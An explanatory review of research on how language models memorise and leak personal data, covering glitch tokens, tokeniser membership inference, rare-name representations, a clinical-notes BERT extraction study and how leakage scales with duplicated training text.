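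GPT-2 and BERT have tied embeddings, which means that each entry has one vector for both input and output. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) gives the formulas. In these models, training updates to the output vector of an unused token also change its input vector, because the two are the same. BERT also adds a learned bias to the score of each entry. For an unused entry, the gradient of this bias is $p_i$, so training lowers it too.

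Training pushes all unused entries in nearly the same way, so their output vectors end up pointing in a similar direction. The network can make all of them improbable at once by adding a constant to its hidden states. Kobayashi and colleagues found such a constant in GPT-2, where it lowers the probability of rare words in general. When they removed it from the smallest GPT-2, the gap between the model's average predictions and the real word frequencies (the KL divergence) grew from 0.14 to 0.83. In the largest GPT-2, the gap grew only to 0.17, so bigger models seem to handle frequency mostly in some other way.

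None of these pushes depends on what the unused entry spells. By the data processing inequality, an unused entry for "Quenvold" would hold no more information about Marit Quenvold than any other unused entry. But if one page names her and the tokeniser splits her surname into familiar pieces, each piece is the right answer at some position, and training pushes its entry towards the hidden state there. Other words share these pieces, so whatever the model retains about her must lie mostly in how the rest of the network processes that sequence.

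### Usernames that became tokens

Some real vocabulary entries come close to the unused one in the calculation. They are known as glitch tokens because models often behave oddly when one appears in a prompt. Willison (2023) reported that GPT-4 could not repeat the string "davidjl" (with a space in front) and wrote "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL" instead. The string has its own entry in the vocabulary and probably comes from davidjl123, a Reddit user with 163,477 posts on r/counting, a forum whose members count upwards together. *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, an investigation of where glitch tokens come from, explains that the tokeniser cut off the digits.

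A comment on *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*, an early post about these tokens, suggests that the usernames became tokens because they were so frequent in the tokeniser's Reddit data, and that the developers later filtered most of the counting posts out of the model's training text. OpenAI never released that text, so this explanation is partly guesswork, but it fits OpenWebText, a public reconstruction. *Glitch token catalog almost a full clear* counts how many of OpenWebText's 20,610 files contain each GPT-2 token, and the rarest tokens are largely the known glitch tokens. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* lists a count of 0 for SolidGoldMagikarp and for TheNitromeFan, and 29 for petertodd.

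To find such entries, Land and Bartolo ranked each model's vocabulary by the length of the input vectors or, for models that use the same vectors for input and output, by how closely the vectors pointed in the direction typical of unused entries. They tested the most suspicious 2% with repetitive prompts that make a normal token very probable, and counted an entry as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%. Typically 5–50% of the candidates qualified, which is 0.1–1% of the whole vocabulary. For OLMo, whose training text is public, the rankings closely followed how often each token occurred in that text.

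Apart from vocabulary size, the main cause of under-trained tokens seems to be a mismatch between the text used to build the tokeniser and the text used to train the model. GPT-J uses GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different text. It had 200 confirmed under-trained tokens, including SolidGoldMagikarp, while the largest GPT-2 model had 67. GPT-NeoX, whose developers used the same dataset for the tokeniser and the model, had only 10.

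An entry can also be under-trained because a longer one replaces it. Byte-pair encoding keeps the intermediate entries it uses to build longer ones, such as "han" in the table above. "TheNitrome" is an intermediate entry for "TheNitromeFan", and the tokeniser uses the longer entry wherever the full username occurs. A rare token therefore doesn't always spell a rare string.

A single document can be enough to add an entry to a tokeniser's vocabulary. The developers of StarCoder2, a model for programming, published their tokeniser's training text, and Land and Bartolo traced several strange entries to single files. One file, a list of solutions to a word game, added the Swiss German word "Ostschwizertütsch". The same could happen to a person's name or username if one file repeats it often enough.

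Before claiming that a name was never in the training data, a developer has to check the tokeniser's training text as well as the model's. For davidjl, filtering may have kept nearly everything about the user out of the model's weights, but the vocabulary still has an entry containing most of the username.

### What a published vocabulary reveals

Developers often publish their tokenisers so that customers can check how many tokens they pay for. An attacker can look for traces of particular sources in them. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, use a simple model of when this works. A string $t$ becomes an entry if it occurs often enough in the tokeniser's text:

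$$B(t) + n(t) \ge \theta,$$

where $n(t)$ is its count in the source that interests the attacker, $B(t)$ is its count in everything else, and the threshold $\theta$ (theta) depends on the size of the vocabulary.

Suppose that $\theta$ is 1,000 and that Marit Quenvold posts on a sailing forum as "maritquenvold", without a space. The forum contains this string 990 times, and the rest of the text contains it 20 times. The string becomes an entry only if the forum was included, so its presence in the vocabulary is strong evidence about the forum. The word "harbour" would be an entry either way and reveals nothing. Neither would a page that mentions her once, because a single occurrence is nowhere near the threshold. The username heron52 would probably leave no trace either if the tokeniser separates letters from digits, since "heron" is an ordinary word. The people this method exposes are thus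 those whose names or usernames are frequent in one source and rare elsewhere. (The model is only approximate, because real entries also compete with one another for places.)

Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, tested how well a tokeniser's vocabulary reveals which websites were in its training data. They trained tokenisers on a random half of 4,133 sites and compared each vocabulary with those of 96 other tokenisers they had trained, some with the site in question and some without it. The AUC was 0.693 for a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens and 0.771 for one of 200,000. With false alarms limited to 1%, the attack on the larger vocabulary found 34.6% of the sites in the training data. Sites with more pages were easier to detect.

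Jain and colleagues raised the AUC for the larger vocabulary to 0.875 by measuring how much of a site's text falls on rare entries. They also tested several defences. When they deleted every entry with fewer than 64 occurrences, an attacker who knew about the deletion still achieved an AUC of 0.761. A stricter version lowered the AUC to about 0.59 but required removing about 115,000 entries. These results concern membership inference for websites, and a website is a much easier target than a single person mentioned on it.

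### Vocabulary size and what the model memorises

Vocabulary size also affects how well a model memorises. In *How BPE Affects Memorization in Transformers*, Kharitonov, Baroni and Hupkes (2021) gave random labels to 367,388 pairs of sentences, so a model could learn the labels only by memorising them. A small encoder, a network that reads a whole text and classifies it, fitted about 87% of the labels with a vocabulary of 611 subwords and over 98% with 18,336. A left-to-right model and a BERT-style model started at 94% and 97% and quickly reached 100% as the vocabulary grew. The effect remained when the researchers held the number of weights constant.

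They found the same trend on less artificial tasks. With true labels, membership inference worked better against models with larger vocabularies. Left-to-right models trained on 14 million questions with answers also reproduced more of the answers when they had larger vocabularies.

Kharitonov and colleagues suspect that a larger vocabulary helps a model memorise because it cuts the same text into fewer tokens, so the network has fewer positions to connect. Their evidence comes mostly from ruling out two other explanations. If the benefit came from removing redundancy, it should disappear on random strings of zeros and ones, which cannot be compressed, but it persisted. If it came from having more distinct tokens, then randomly replacing each token with one of two synonyms ("cat1" or "cat2") should also help. This made memorisation worse at first, and helped only at much larger vocabulary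 sizes.

The experiments also used small models, which were trained for up to 500 passes over the data in the test with random labels. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, therefore reports the finding only for small models, such as those with about 18 million parameters. The experiments did not compare names within one model either, so they do not show that a model memorises more about a Hansen than about a Quenvold because "Hansen" is a single token.

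Later work on Arabic shows that representing a name as a single token can even make it harder for a model to recognise. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, asked models to pick out names, places and dishes from Arabic sentences. The models had trouble with Arab entities that the tokeniser kept whole, and more so when the tokeniser had a larger Arabic vocabulary. Many of these entities have names that are also ordinary words. The dish makloube, for example, has a name that also means "flipped", so its token often occurs in text unrelated to food. Models also did poorly on many entities that occurred fewer than ten times in a large web collection, and did best on those with roughly 1,000 to 100,000 occurrences. The test measured recognition in a given sentence, not memorisation, but it is a further reason not to treat a token's frequency as that of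 the person or thing it names.

### How models represent rare first names

Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, studied 3,757 American first names in BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet. They counted how often each name appeared in the models' training texts or in public approximations of them. Frequent names were much more likely to be single tokens. The rank correlation between frequency and single tokenization (1 is a perfect match in order) was 0.835 for BERT, 0.772 for GPT-2, 0.792 for XLNet and 0.630 for T5.

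Some groups' names are split into several tokens more often than others'. BERT has a single token for 61.9% of the names most common among white men, but for only 12.2% of those most common among Hispanic women and 8.1% among Black women. In GPT-2, the shares are similar for Black women's names (54.1%) and white men's (53.5%). The list has only 37 Black women's names, so the figures for that group are not very reliable.

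Wolfe and Caliskan then took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing the name Taylor and replaced it with each of the other names in turn. In each model, they compared the internal vectors for the same name across the sentences. Rarer names had more similar vectors, which means their representations changed less with context. The rank correlations between frequency and similarity ranged from −0.523 to −0.763. Splitting names into pieces may account for part of this, because the vector for a later piece also draws on the earlier pieces, which are the same in every sentence.

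The paper also concluded that the models had overfitted rare names, that is, tied them too closely to the few contexts in which they had occurred. It based this on a second measurement, which compared a name's vectors in later layers with its initial vector. Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reports that a programming error had affected this measurement, and that the correlation with frequency was no longer significant after the correction. The paper therefore no longer directly supports the idea that models memorise rare names. Its remaining result, that rare names have less flexible representations, could equally mean that the models had learned very little about them.

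Newer studies confirm that names split into several tokens are rarer on average. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) found this for 608 first names, using counts from Wikipedia and a collection of books. Asian first names in its data are often single tokens, which the paper suggests may be because they are short. They average 4.4 characters, compared with about 6.4 for Hispanic names and 6.5 for Black names.

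Nayeem and Rafiei statistically separated the effects of frequency, length and racial association for 7,469 of the more common names. Names one standard deviation higher in log frequency had 2.94 times the odds of being a single token in at least one vocabulary, and names one standard deviation longer had 0.51 times the odds. At equal frequency and length, names associated with Black people had 0.42 times the odds of those associated with white people. However, the frequencies seem to be counts of voters, and a name can be common among voters but rare in the text used to train tokenisers.

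Nayeem and Rafiei also compared 200 pairs of names matched for frequency, length and demographic group. In each pair, one name was a single token and the other was split into two or three. In prompts about fellowships, hiring, medical care and loans, the models' internal probabilities for words such as "excellent" or "worried" differed systematically between single-token and split names. The researchers do not conclude that splitting causes the difference, because they could not observe how often each name had occurred in the models' training text.

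## Patient names in clinical notes: the study that stated the argument

Lehman and colleagues wanted to know whether a hospital could safely publish a language model trained on its patients' notes. US law forbids the hospital to share notes that identify patients, but nobody knew how much the model's weights would reveal. So they trained BERT on hospital notes and tried to extract the patients' names and illnesses. Most of the attempts failed. The notes seldom mention names, which might explain the failures, but most of the attempts also failed on a model that had seen each name thousands of times. The study is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that models memorise little about names they rarely see.

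### Putting names back into the notes

The notes come from MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records whose makers had replaced the patients' names with placeholders. Lehman and colleagues replaced the placeholders with random names. Every patient got a unique surname, but only 11.5% got a unique first name. The researchers used only surnames that occur at least 400 times in US census data, so they would have excluded a name as unusual as Quenvold.

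Of the 46,520 patients, 27,906 appear by name in at least one note. That is 60%, though the paper gives 61.3%. Lehman and colleagues used the patients they had set aside as a comparison group to test whether the model recognised a name.

Even the 27,906 names are rare in the notes. About 0.3% of sentences contain a patient's surname. By the paper's counts, 220,782 notes mention a patient's surname, or about eight notes per named patient. But training passed over the text about 29 times, so the average surname appeared roughly 230 times during training, and a surname that occurred once in the notes appeared about 29 times.

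BERT learns by predicting hidden words, so these exposures are less useful than they sound. Lehman and colleagues made three copies of the text, chose which words to hide in each before training began, and reused those copies throughout. Each word had a 15% chance of being hidden in each copy, so a surname that occurred once had only a $1 - 0.85^3$, or 39%, chance of ever being a word the model had to predict, however often training repeated the sentence.

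### Asking for a condition, given the name

Lehman and colleagues scored the answers against two separate lists of each patient's conditions. One came from the diagnosis codes attached to the records (6,841 different codes, about 14 per patient), and the other came from a program called MedCAT, which extracted conditions from the notes (2,672 different conditions, about 30 per patient).

They then gave the model a sentence such as "Mrs. Marit Quenvold is a yo patient with", followed by blanks. ("Yo" is short for "year-old", and the age is missing because the training text had no digits.) They ranked the conditions by how well the model predicted their words in the blanks. Conditions with longer names scored better because of their length, so they compared only conditions with the same number of tokens. The AUC here is the probability that a condition the patient has ranks above one she does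 not have.

| How the conditions were ranked | AUC, diagnosis codes | AUC, extracted conditions |
|---|---|---|
| By frequency, ignoring the name | 0.926 | 0.933 |
| BERT Base trained on the notes | 0.614 | 0.529 |
| BERT Large trained on the notes | 0.654 | 0.667 |
| BERT Base, name before every sentence | 0.616 | 0.541 |
| BERT Base, template sentences only | 0.614 | 0.784 |

The top row is the condition-frequency baseline, which ranks conditions by how many patients have them and gives every patient the same list. If half the patients have high blood pressure and one in a thousand has sarcoidosis, it always ranks high blood pressure higher, which is usually right. It therefore reaches an AUC of 0.926 without memorizing anything about individual patients. The frequencies come from MIMIC-III, which an attacker would not have, but Lehman and colleagues think other medical data would give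 similar ones.

So the model's AUC of 0.614 is no evidence of association, but falling short of the baseline doesn't rule one out either. A model can be bad at judging how common illnesses are and still have learned something about one patient. The cleanest check would be to keep the sentence, swap in another patient's name, and see whether Marit Quenvold's conditions drop in the ranking. The study's closest test removes the whole sentence and leaves only the blanks, which lowers the AUC for diagnosis codes from 0.614 to 0.496. But the removed words also indicated that an illness would follow, so the drop may have nothing to do with the name.

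Lehman and colleagues also tried to make the leak easier. For one model, they put each patient's name in front of every sentence in that patient's notes. With 77 million sentences, this raised the average number of mentions per patient from about eight to about 2,800, but the AUC hardly changed.

Lehman and colleagues trained another BERT model without the notes, using only artificial sentences in the same form as the test sentences, one for each patient and each of that patient's extracted conditions. This raised the AUC for extracted conditions to 0.784. The AUC for diagnosis codes stayed at 0.614, but the training sentences did not use the code descriptions. When blanks replaced the names, the AUC for extracted conditions fell from 0.784 to 0.595, the largest fall for any model. Lehman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had memorised links between patients and conditions.

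Even so, the template-only BERT model retained little about the less common illnesses. For conditions that fewer than 50 patients had, it reached 0.570, against 0.794 for the frequency baseline. Each of its roughly 820,000 training sentences stated a patient's condition next to the name, and the training schedule implies that the model processed each sentence at least 60 times.

### Looking inside the model

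Researchers use a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, to look for information that the model's answers may not reveal. Lehman and colleagues trained a probe on BERT's vectors for sentences linking a patient with a condition, to tell true links from false ones. On diagnosis codes it reached an AUC of 0.917, but it reached 0.932 when they cut the sentences down to the condition alone. The probe had evidently learned which conditions are common, and the patient's name contributed nothing.

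They then trained a separate probe for each of several hundred conditions, so that a probe could not score well just by favoring common conditions. They grouped the conditions by frequency, and the average AUCs for the groups ranged from 0.439 to 0.577, which is close to chance.

Lehman and colleagues trained these probes on some patients and tested them on others, so a probe could succeed only if BERT represented "has diabetes" in a similar way for different names. If the model had stored each patient's illness as a separate, arbitrary fact, the probe would have missed it. Where only two to five patients had a condition, the probe also had almost no examples to learn from.

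Simpler models had already leaked more. Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings*, studied static word vectors, which represent each word with the same list of numbers in every context. They removed 99% of the names from 400,000 consultation notes, to imitate an anonymisation program that misses a few. This left 650 full names. They then paired the name words whose vectors were closest. Of more than 170,000 possible pairs, they examined the 600 closest, and in the best setting 411 of these (68.5%) were real full names.

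They also found a statistical relation between a patient's name and her diagnoses, which was stronger for rare names than for common ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a model memorised little about names it rarely saw. A likely reason is that "Quenvold" would have its own vector here, shaped only by the few notes that mention her, while the vector for "Anna" would average over many patients. BERT has no single vector for a surname that its tokeniser splits.

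The finding on diagnoses is less secure than the one on names. Names lay farther from their own patients' diagnoses than from other diagnoses, which surprised Abdalla and colleagues. Patients' real diagnoses tend to be common ones, so if common diagnoses lay far from all names, the same difference would appear even if the model had memorized nothing about individual patients. In up to 62% of random trials, an attack based on these distances did better than always guessing the most common diagnoses, but its first guess was right at most 8% of the time.

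Lehman and colleagues ran a similar comparison on BERT and counted a leak only if patients' names lay closer to those patients' own conditions. The names lay slightly farther away, so the paper reports no leak. But Abdalla and colleagues had found their signal in names lying farther away, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether BERT leaks.

### Recognising a name

Lehman and colleagues also tried the more basic task of distinguishing the 27,906 patients named in the notes from the 18,614 who were not. A probe on BERT's vector for the full name had an AUC of 0.508 when BERT had been trained on the notes, and 0.498 when it had not.

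Another test supplied the first name and measured how well the model predicted the surname. The AUC was 0.503 after normal training, 0.517 with names before every sentence, and 0.733 for the template-only model. So BERT can learn to recognise surnames under favourable conditions. The ordinary notes didn't provide those conditions, since only about one sentence in 7,700 contains both of a patient's names.

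General pretraining made a small effect even harder to see. The probability BERT assigns to a surname depends mostly on how common the surname is in the text BERT was trained on before the notes. Because names were assigned randomly, this favours neither group of patients, but it spreads the scores so widely that a slight increase from one mention in a note could easily go undetected. The effect is even harder to detect with first names, because patients who are never named in the notes usually share a first name with others who are.

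*Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) removed much of this noise with a reference model. It compared a passage's probability under Lehman and colleagues' BERT with its probability under a BERT trained on medical articles, so a passage that was difficult for both models no longer counted as unfamiliar. Earlier work, such as *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models* (2021), had used only the attacked model's loss. With the reference model, the AUC for telling training passages from other MIMIC-III passages rose from 0.66 to 0.90. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the attack found 79% of the training passages instead of 16%.

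This shows that BERT had memorised far more about the notes than the simple tests suggested, but not that it had memorised names. Vakili and Dalianis (2023), in *Using Membership Inference Attacks to Evaluate Privacy-Preserving Language Modeling Fails*, ran the same attack on sentences that contained patients' names, then replaced every name with a different one and ran it again. The AUC fell from 0.882 to 0.865. Almost all of the signal therefore came from the rest of the sentence, and the attack still classified sentences as training data when the model had never seen them with the new names.

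Mireshghallah and colleagues report an even higher AUC, 0.96, for the model trained on text with a name before every sentence. However, the comparison passages did not have names in front of them, so the attack may simply have detected the difference in format.

Notes can therefore expose patients without naming them. *De-identification is not enough* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.79 for judging whether a note containing no names was in the training data of a program that assigns diagnosis codes. In *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025), an attack that used indirect identifiers found 31% of the patients in RoBERTa Large's training data at a false-alarm rate of 1%. RoBERTa Large is a relative of BERT with about 340 million weights. For a BERT model a third of that size, the attack found 10%.

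Hospitals that want to train a model on clinical notes usually remove the patients' names first. Vakili, Lamproudis and colleagues (2022) did this automatically for a very large Swedish collection in *Downstream Task Performance of BERT Models Pre-Trained Using Automatically De-Identified Clinical Data*. Removing names moves most patients from "rarely named" to "never named". The exceptions are patients whose names the program misses, and whether a model memorises rare names matters most for them.

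### Sentences the model writes

The study's most ambiguous result comes from text generated by the models. BERT only fills in blanks, so Lehman and colleagues produced text by repeatedly refilling the positions in a passage. They generated 500,000 passages from each of three models and searched them for patients' names and conditions.

The model trained on the notes put a true condition next to a patient's name in 23.5% of cases. An ordinary BERT not trained on the notes did so in 12.2%, and the model trained with names before every sentence did so in 4.2%. Lehman and colleagues call the result intriguing but inconclusive, since the model might have learned only which conditions are common in the hospital, rather than anything about individual patients.

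The paper is also unclear about which sentences the percentages are based on. The text describes sentences that contain both a patient's name and a condition, while the table describes all sentences with a patient's name. Vakili and Dalianis (2021), in *Are Clinical BERT Models Privacy Preserving?*, counted again and found a true condition in 23.5% of the sentences and a wrong one in 28.3%. This fits the table's description, because nearly half the sentences contain neither, whereas under the text's description every sentence would contain a condition.

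The difference matters for the comparison with ordinary BERT. A model that was not trained on hospital notes presumably generates text about illness less often, so it would produce fewer true conditions next to patients' names even if neither model had memorized any patients.

Vakili and Dalianis found other reasons for doubt. Most of the conditions in the generated text were among the ten most common, and many were as vague as "pain" or "edema". A sentence counted as a match if any patient with that first name or surname had the condition. In their own samples, about 10% of the matches involved the name "Max", which is also an ordinary word. Many of the other names in the output do not occur in the notes, so BERT must have learned them from general text.

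They also used better sampling methods, in case clumsy text had been hiding the leaks. The text became more natural, but the share with a true condition rose only to between 24.1% and 25.5%. The model does seem to have memorized one patient's note, because the name Coleman appeared with myoclonic jerking, an uncommon symptom, as it did in that note. An average over half a million passages can easily hide a few patients like this.

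Names on their own were easier to extract than illnesses. Lehman and colleagues ranked the names in each model's output by how much more probable they were under that model than under a comparison model. For the model trained on notes with names added before every sentence, 84 of the top 100 belonged to patients named in the notes, compared with 16 for the model trained on the unaltered notes. The thousands of extra mentions left the model with a clear memory of the names but hardly any of the patients' illnesses.

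The absence of a name from generated text is weak evidence that the model does not retain it. Lee (2018), in *Natural language generation for electronic health records*, trained a model to write the short complaints that emergency departments record on arrival. Physicians' names occurred in 224 of 1.6 million real complaints and in none of the 1.6 million generated ones. But Lee had first deleted every record containing a word that occurred fewer than ten times, so the rarest names were never in the training data. The model also tended to generate frequent words.

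### Why thousands of extra mentions barely helped

Raising the number of mentions from eight to 2,800 made almost no difference to the attacks on illnesses, which suggests that rarity was not the only reason they failed.

The way the names were added probably explains part of this. The name was put before every sentence, so a passage of several sentences contained it several times, and the model could fill in a hidden name by copying it from the sentence before. Likewise, the neighbouring sentences of a note are usually a better clue to a hidden condition than the patient's name is. If "insulin" and "blood sugar" appear nearby, the model can predict "diabetes" with little help from the name. In the template sentences, the name was the only clue to the condition, and BERT did learn some of the links.

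The masked objective probably also contributed. If a one-word condition appeared beside a name once, it had a 39% chance of ever being a prediction target, the same as a surname. The test hid all the words of a condition at once, which happened much less often in training for conditions of several words. Lehman and colleagues expected left-to-right models and larger models to leak more, and they advised others to publish only models trained on fully de-identified notes.

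The study therefore supports a fairly narrow conclusion. Someone who had only a patient's name and used simple methods could not get her illnesses out of a BERT trained on these notes. The names were rare, but the training objective, the model's size, the weakness of the tests and the surrounding text could each have produced the same result. The experiment with added names suggests that rarity was not the main obstacle.

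### Generative models trained on health records

Later studies examined left-to-right models and used tests that separate memorization from general medical knowledge. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on medical literature and one fine-tuned on 10,000 inpatient records. They gave each model the beginning of a text and checked whether it reproduced what followed. This measures what someone who already has part of a patient's note could extract. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) proposes tests for models trained on medical codes instead of free text, and measures how the risk varies with what the attacker already knows.

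Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, used canaries to deal with the problem of guessable illnesses. They trained a small GPT-2-type model on the coded records of 228,508 patients, which contain no names, and ended each record with a random label, A or B, as a canary. Given the rest of the record, the model recovered the labels of training patients with an AUC of at most 0.549, compared with 0.500 for patients outside the training data. A model they deliberately overtrained on just 1,000 patients reached an AUC of 1.000, so the test can detect strong memorisation.

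The 0.549 is weak but clean evidence of memory. Stibbe and colleagues found no such evidence for real diagnoses. They gave the model the shortest opening that distinguished a patient's record from all others and had it continue the record. For patients with depression, the diagnosis appeared in 16.4% of the continuations if the patient was in the training data and in 16.8% if not. But the openings were very short, and the diagnosis often comes much later in a record.

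The most similar later study to Lehman and colleagues' found a much larger leak. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) took Qwen3.5-9B, an open left-to-right model with 9 billion weights, and trained it further on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of small family practices. The notes contained the patients' real names. Every patient had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses, among them HIV, depression and a past abortion, so the study shows how bad a leak could be in a group of patients whom exposure could seriously harm.

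For each diagnosis, the study compared patients in the training data with patients outside it who had a similar age, sex and number of notes. This is a better control than a frequency baseline because the model can guess equally well for both groups, so only memorization can produce a difference between them.

| What the attacker knows | Average AUC, patients in the training data | Advantage over patients not in it |
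|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, job and family details | 0.528 | 0.000 |
| The same, plus the name | 0.568 | 0.020 |
| The same, plus some medications | 0.593 | 0.024 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and practice | 0.739 | 0.223 |

An attacker who had a name and some public facts learned almost nothing beyond what a good guess would have supplied, much as in Lehman and colleagues' tests. When the attacker had the details from an appointment reminder, the AUC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, counting only outputs that mentioned the diagnosis. About 96% of the outputs contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's own notes, and these outputs drew on an average of 2.8 different notes.

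Not all of the copied text was revealing, since Ronaghi and colleagues classed 36% of the copied tokens as standard phrases, such as lists of symptoms that the patient did not have. But the model had memorized the sensitive diagnoses, and a prompt with the name and public facts did not make it produce them. Prompts with appointment details may have worked partly because they resemble the beginning of a real note. A test like Lehman and colleagues', which supplies only the name, would have missed most of this leak.

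The patients in this study had about 14 notes each, and the model was trained on each note three times. If each note gives the name once, the average name had an exposure count of about 42, compared with roughly 230 for the surnames in the BERT experiment. This study's model leaked more than BERT despite the lower count. It was also about 80 times larger, it learned to predict every token from the ones before it, and its training notes began with the name and visit details in a fixed layout. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these differences mattered most.

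## How leakage grows with the number of exposures

To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers need to compare texts that differ as little as possible except in how often they occur. Some count duplicates already in web text, while others insert invented personal details a chosen number of times. Leakage nearly always rises with the number of copies, but the number needed for a leak varies greatly, even for the same model.

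### Duplicates in web text

Web collections contain a lot of repeated text, such as quotations, advertisements and licence terms. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, counted how often 100-character sequences occur in OpenWebText and in C4, a web collection nearly 20 times as large. They then generated large amounts of text, without a prompt, from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and checked how often each sequence appeared in the output.

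The models wrote a sequence with 10 copies in the training text about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one copy, so the rate grew over this range roughly as the cube of the number of copies. A model that drew passages at random from its training text would write the sequence with 10 copies only 10 times as often. The models hardly ever wrote sequences with a single copy.

Extra passes over the data had a weaker effect than extra copies. Doubling the number of passes roughly tripled the output of training sequences at every level of duplication, while doubling the copies would multiply it by eight under a cubic relation. Counting a second copy and a second pass as equal exposures is therefore only an approximation. Part of the difference may come from the text itself. Kandpal and colleagues did not choose which sequences had many copies, and text that a thousand websites reuse is often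 formulaic and easy to predict.

They also tried membership inference on the models' output, to separate sequences copied from training text from new ones. For sequences with one copy in the training text, all three of their scores had an AUC close to 0.5, compared with up to 0.90 for sequences with many copies. But when they allowed false alarms on only 0.1% of the new sequences, they could still find about 10% of the single-copy ones with the best score, 100 times what chance would give. An attacker would still get about ten false alarms for every real find at that detection rate, because only about one in 1,000 of the generated sequences was a copy.

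Kandpal and colleagues found that a model trained on C4 reproduced about 20 times less training text when exact repeats of 50 tokens or more were removed from the data first. This method is less effective at protecting information about people than at protecting repeated passages. If ten websites each describe Marit Quenvold in different words and give her email address, they share no string of 50 tokens, so all ten mentions stay in the training text.

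Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured what a model reproduces when the attacker already has the beginning of a passage. They used the GPT-Neo family, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, and counted a passage as extractable if the model reproduced the passage's last 50 tokens exactly. Because most text has few duplicates, they drew equal numbers of passages from each level of duplication.

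The share of extractable passages followed a log-linear pattern:

$$\text{share} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} n,$$

where $n$ is the number of copies and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Each tenfold increase in copies thus adds about the same number of percentage points. The same kind of formula fitted model size, where a tenfold increase added 19 points, and prompt length. The largest model completed 33% of the passages from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450. Guesswork explains little of this, since a GPT-2 model trained on different text completed about 6% of the passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

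This gentler curve is consistent with the cubic one because the two studies measured different things. Kandpal and colleagues measured how often a model writes a sequence unprompted, which can keep multiplying, while Carlini and colleagues measured the share of sequences a model reproduces when prompted, which cannot exceed 100%.

Their results for other model families were less regular. T5 is a Google model that learns by filling in deleted pieces of text, much as BERT does. It found passages with 138 to 158 copies easier to restore than passages with 159 to 196, because many of the former were mostly blank space. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters perfectly restored 3.5% of passages that had 100 copies, while a GPT-Neo model of about the same size completed 53.6%. The tasks differ slightly, but the gap supports the suspicion that BERT's training objective helped protect the patients in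 Lehman and colleagues' study.

Meta's OPT models leaked far less. One with 66 billion parameters reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. OPT's developers had removed duplicates and used a somewhat different mix of text, and Carlini and colleagues could not tell which of the two caused the difference.

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar rise for real personal data, the email addresses and phone numbers in the Enron corpus. Over 63 runs, the attacks recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once (0.17%) and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times (27%). The recovery rate for addresses barely changed up to 13 occurrences, then climbed steeply. The rate for phone numbers rose from 1.4% to 26.3%.

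These addresses also differ in the text around them. An address usually recurs because it is in someone's email signature, which every reply quotes, so the surrounding text is the same each time. That alone could make it easier to extract than an address that occurs as often in varied text.

### Invented biographies in pretraining

Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the counts at random. They trained their Hubble models, with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted short, templated biographies of invented people into this text. Each biography included a nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and random identifier.

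Wei and colleagues inserted each biography 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, placing each copy as a separate document between two ordinary web pages. They removed web pages that overlapped with the inserted material so that the counts were accurate. Training passed over the text only once, so the number of copies equals the number of exposures. For every model, they also trained an otherwise identical one without the insertions.

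The researchers then simulated attackers who knew different amounts. The best-informed attacker had the whole biography except for one fact and picked that fact from a list of 10 candidates (15 for email addresses). Against the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, this attacker was right nearly 100% of the time once the training data contained 16 copies of a biography. An attacker who had only the name did much worse. The success rate fell further when the model had to write out the answer instead of choosing from a list.

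Facts from the same biography leaked to different degrees despite having the same exposure count. The models reproduced email addresses with high accuracy under every kind of prompt. They reproduced the random identifier when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but never when it contained only the name, because they continued with a generic statement instead. Given the name and nationality, the models could pick most facts from the list almost perfectly at high exposure counts, but they picked the right occupation less than half the time.

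Some of the correct answers were guesses, since even the twins that had never seen the biographies could often infer a nationality from a name. Membership inference measures leakage more cleanly, because the inserted biographies were chosen at random. The table shows the AUC for telling inserted biographies from those left out, based on the model's loss. Both models had trained on 500 billion tokens.

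| Copies | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.506 | 0.538 |
| 4 | 0.557 | 0.652 |
| 16 | 0.696 | 0.897 |
| 64 | 0.928 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

An otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model trained without the insertions stayed between 0.49 and 0.52 on the same test, so the rise in the table comes from memorization. The larger model did almost as well with 1, 4 and 16 copies as the smaller one did with 4, 16 and 64. In this experiment, eight times as many parameters had nearly the same effect as four times as many copies.

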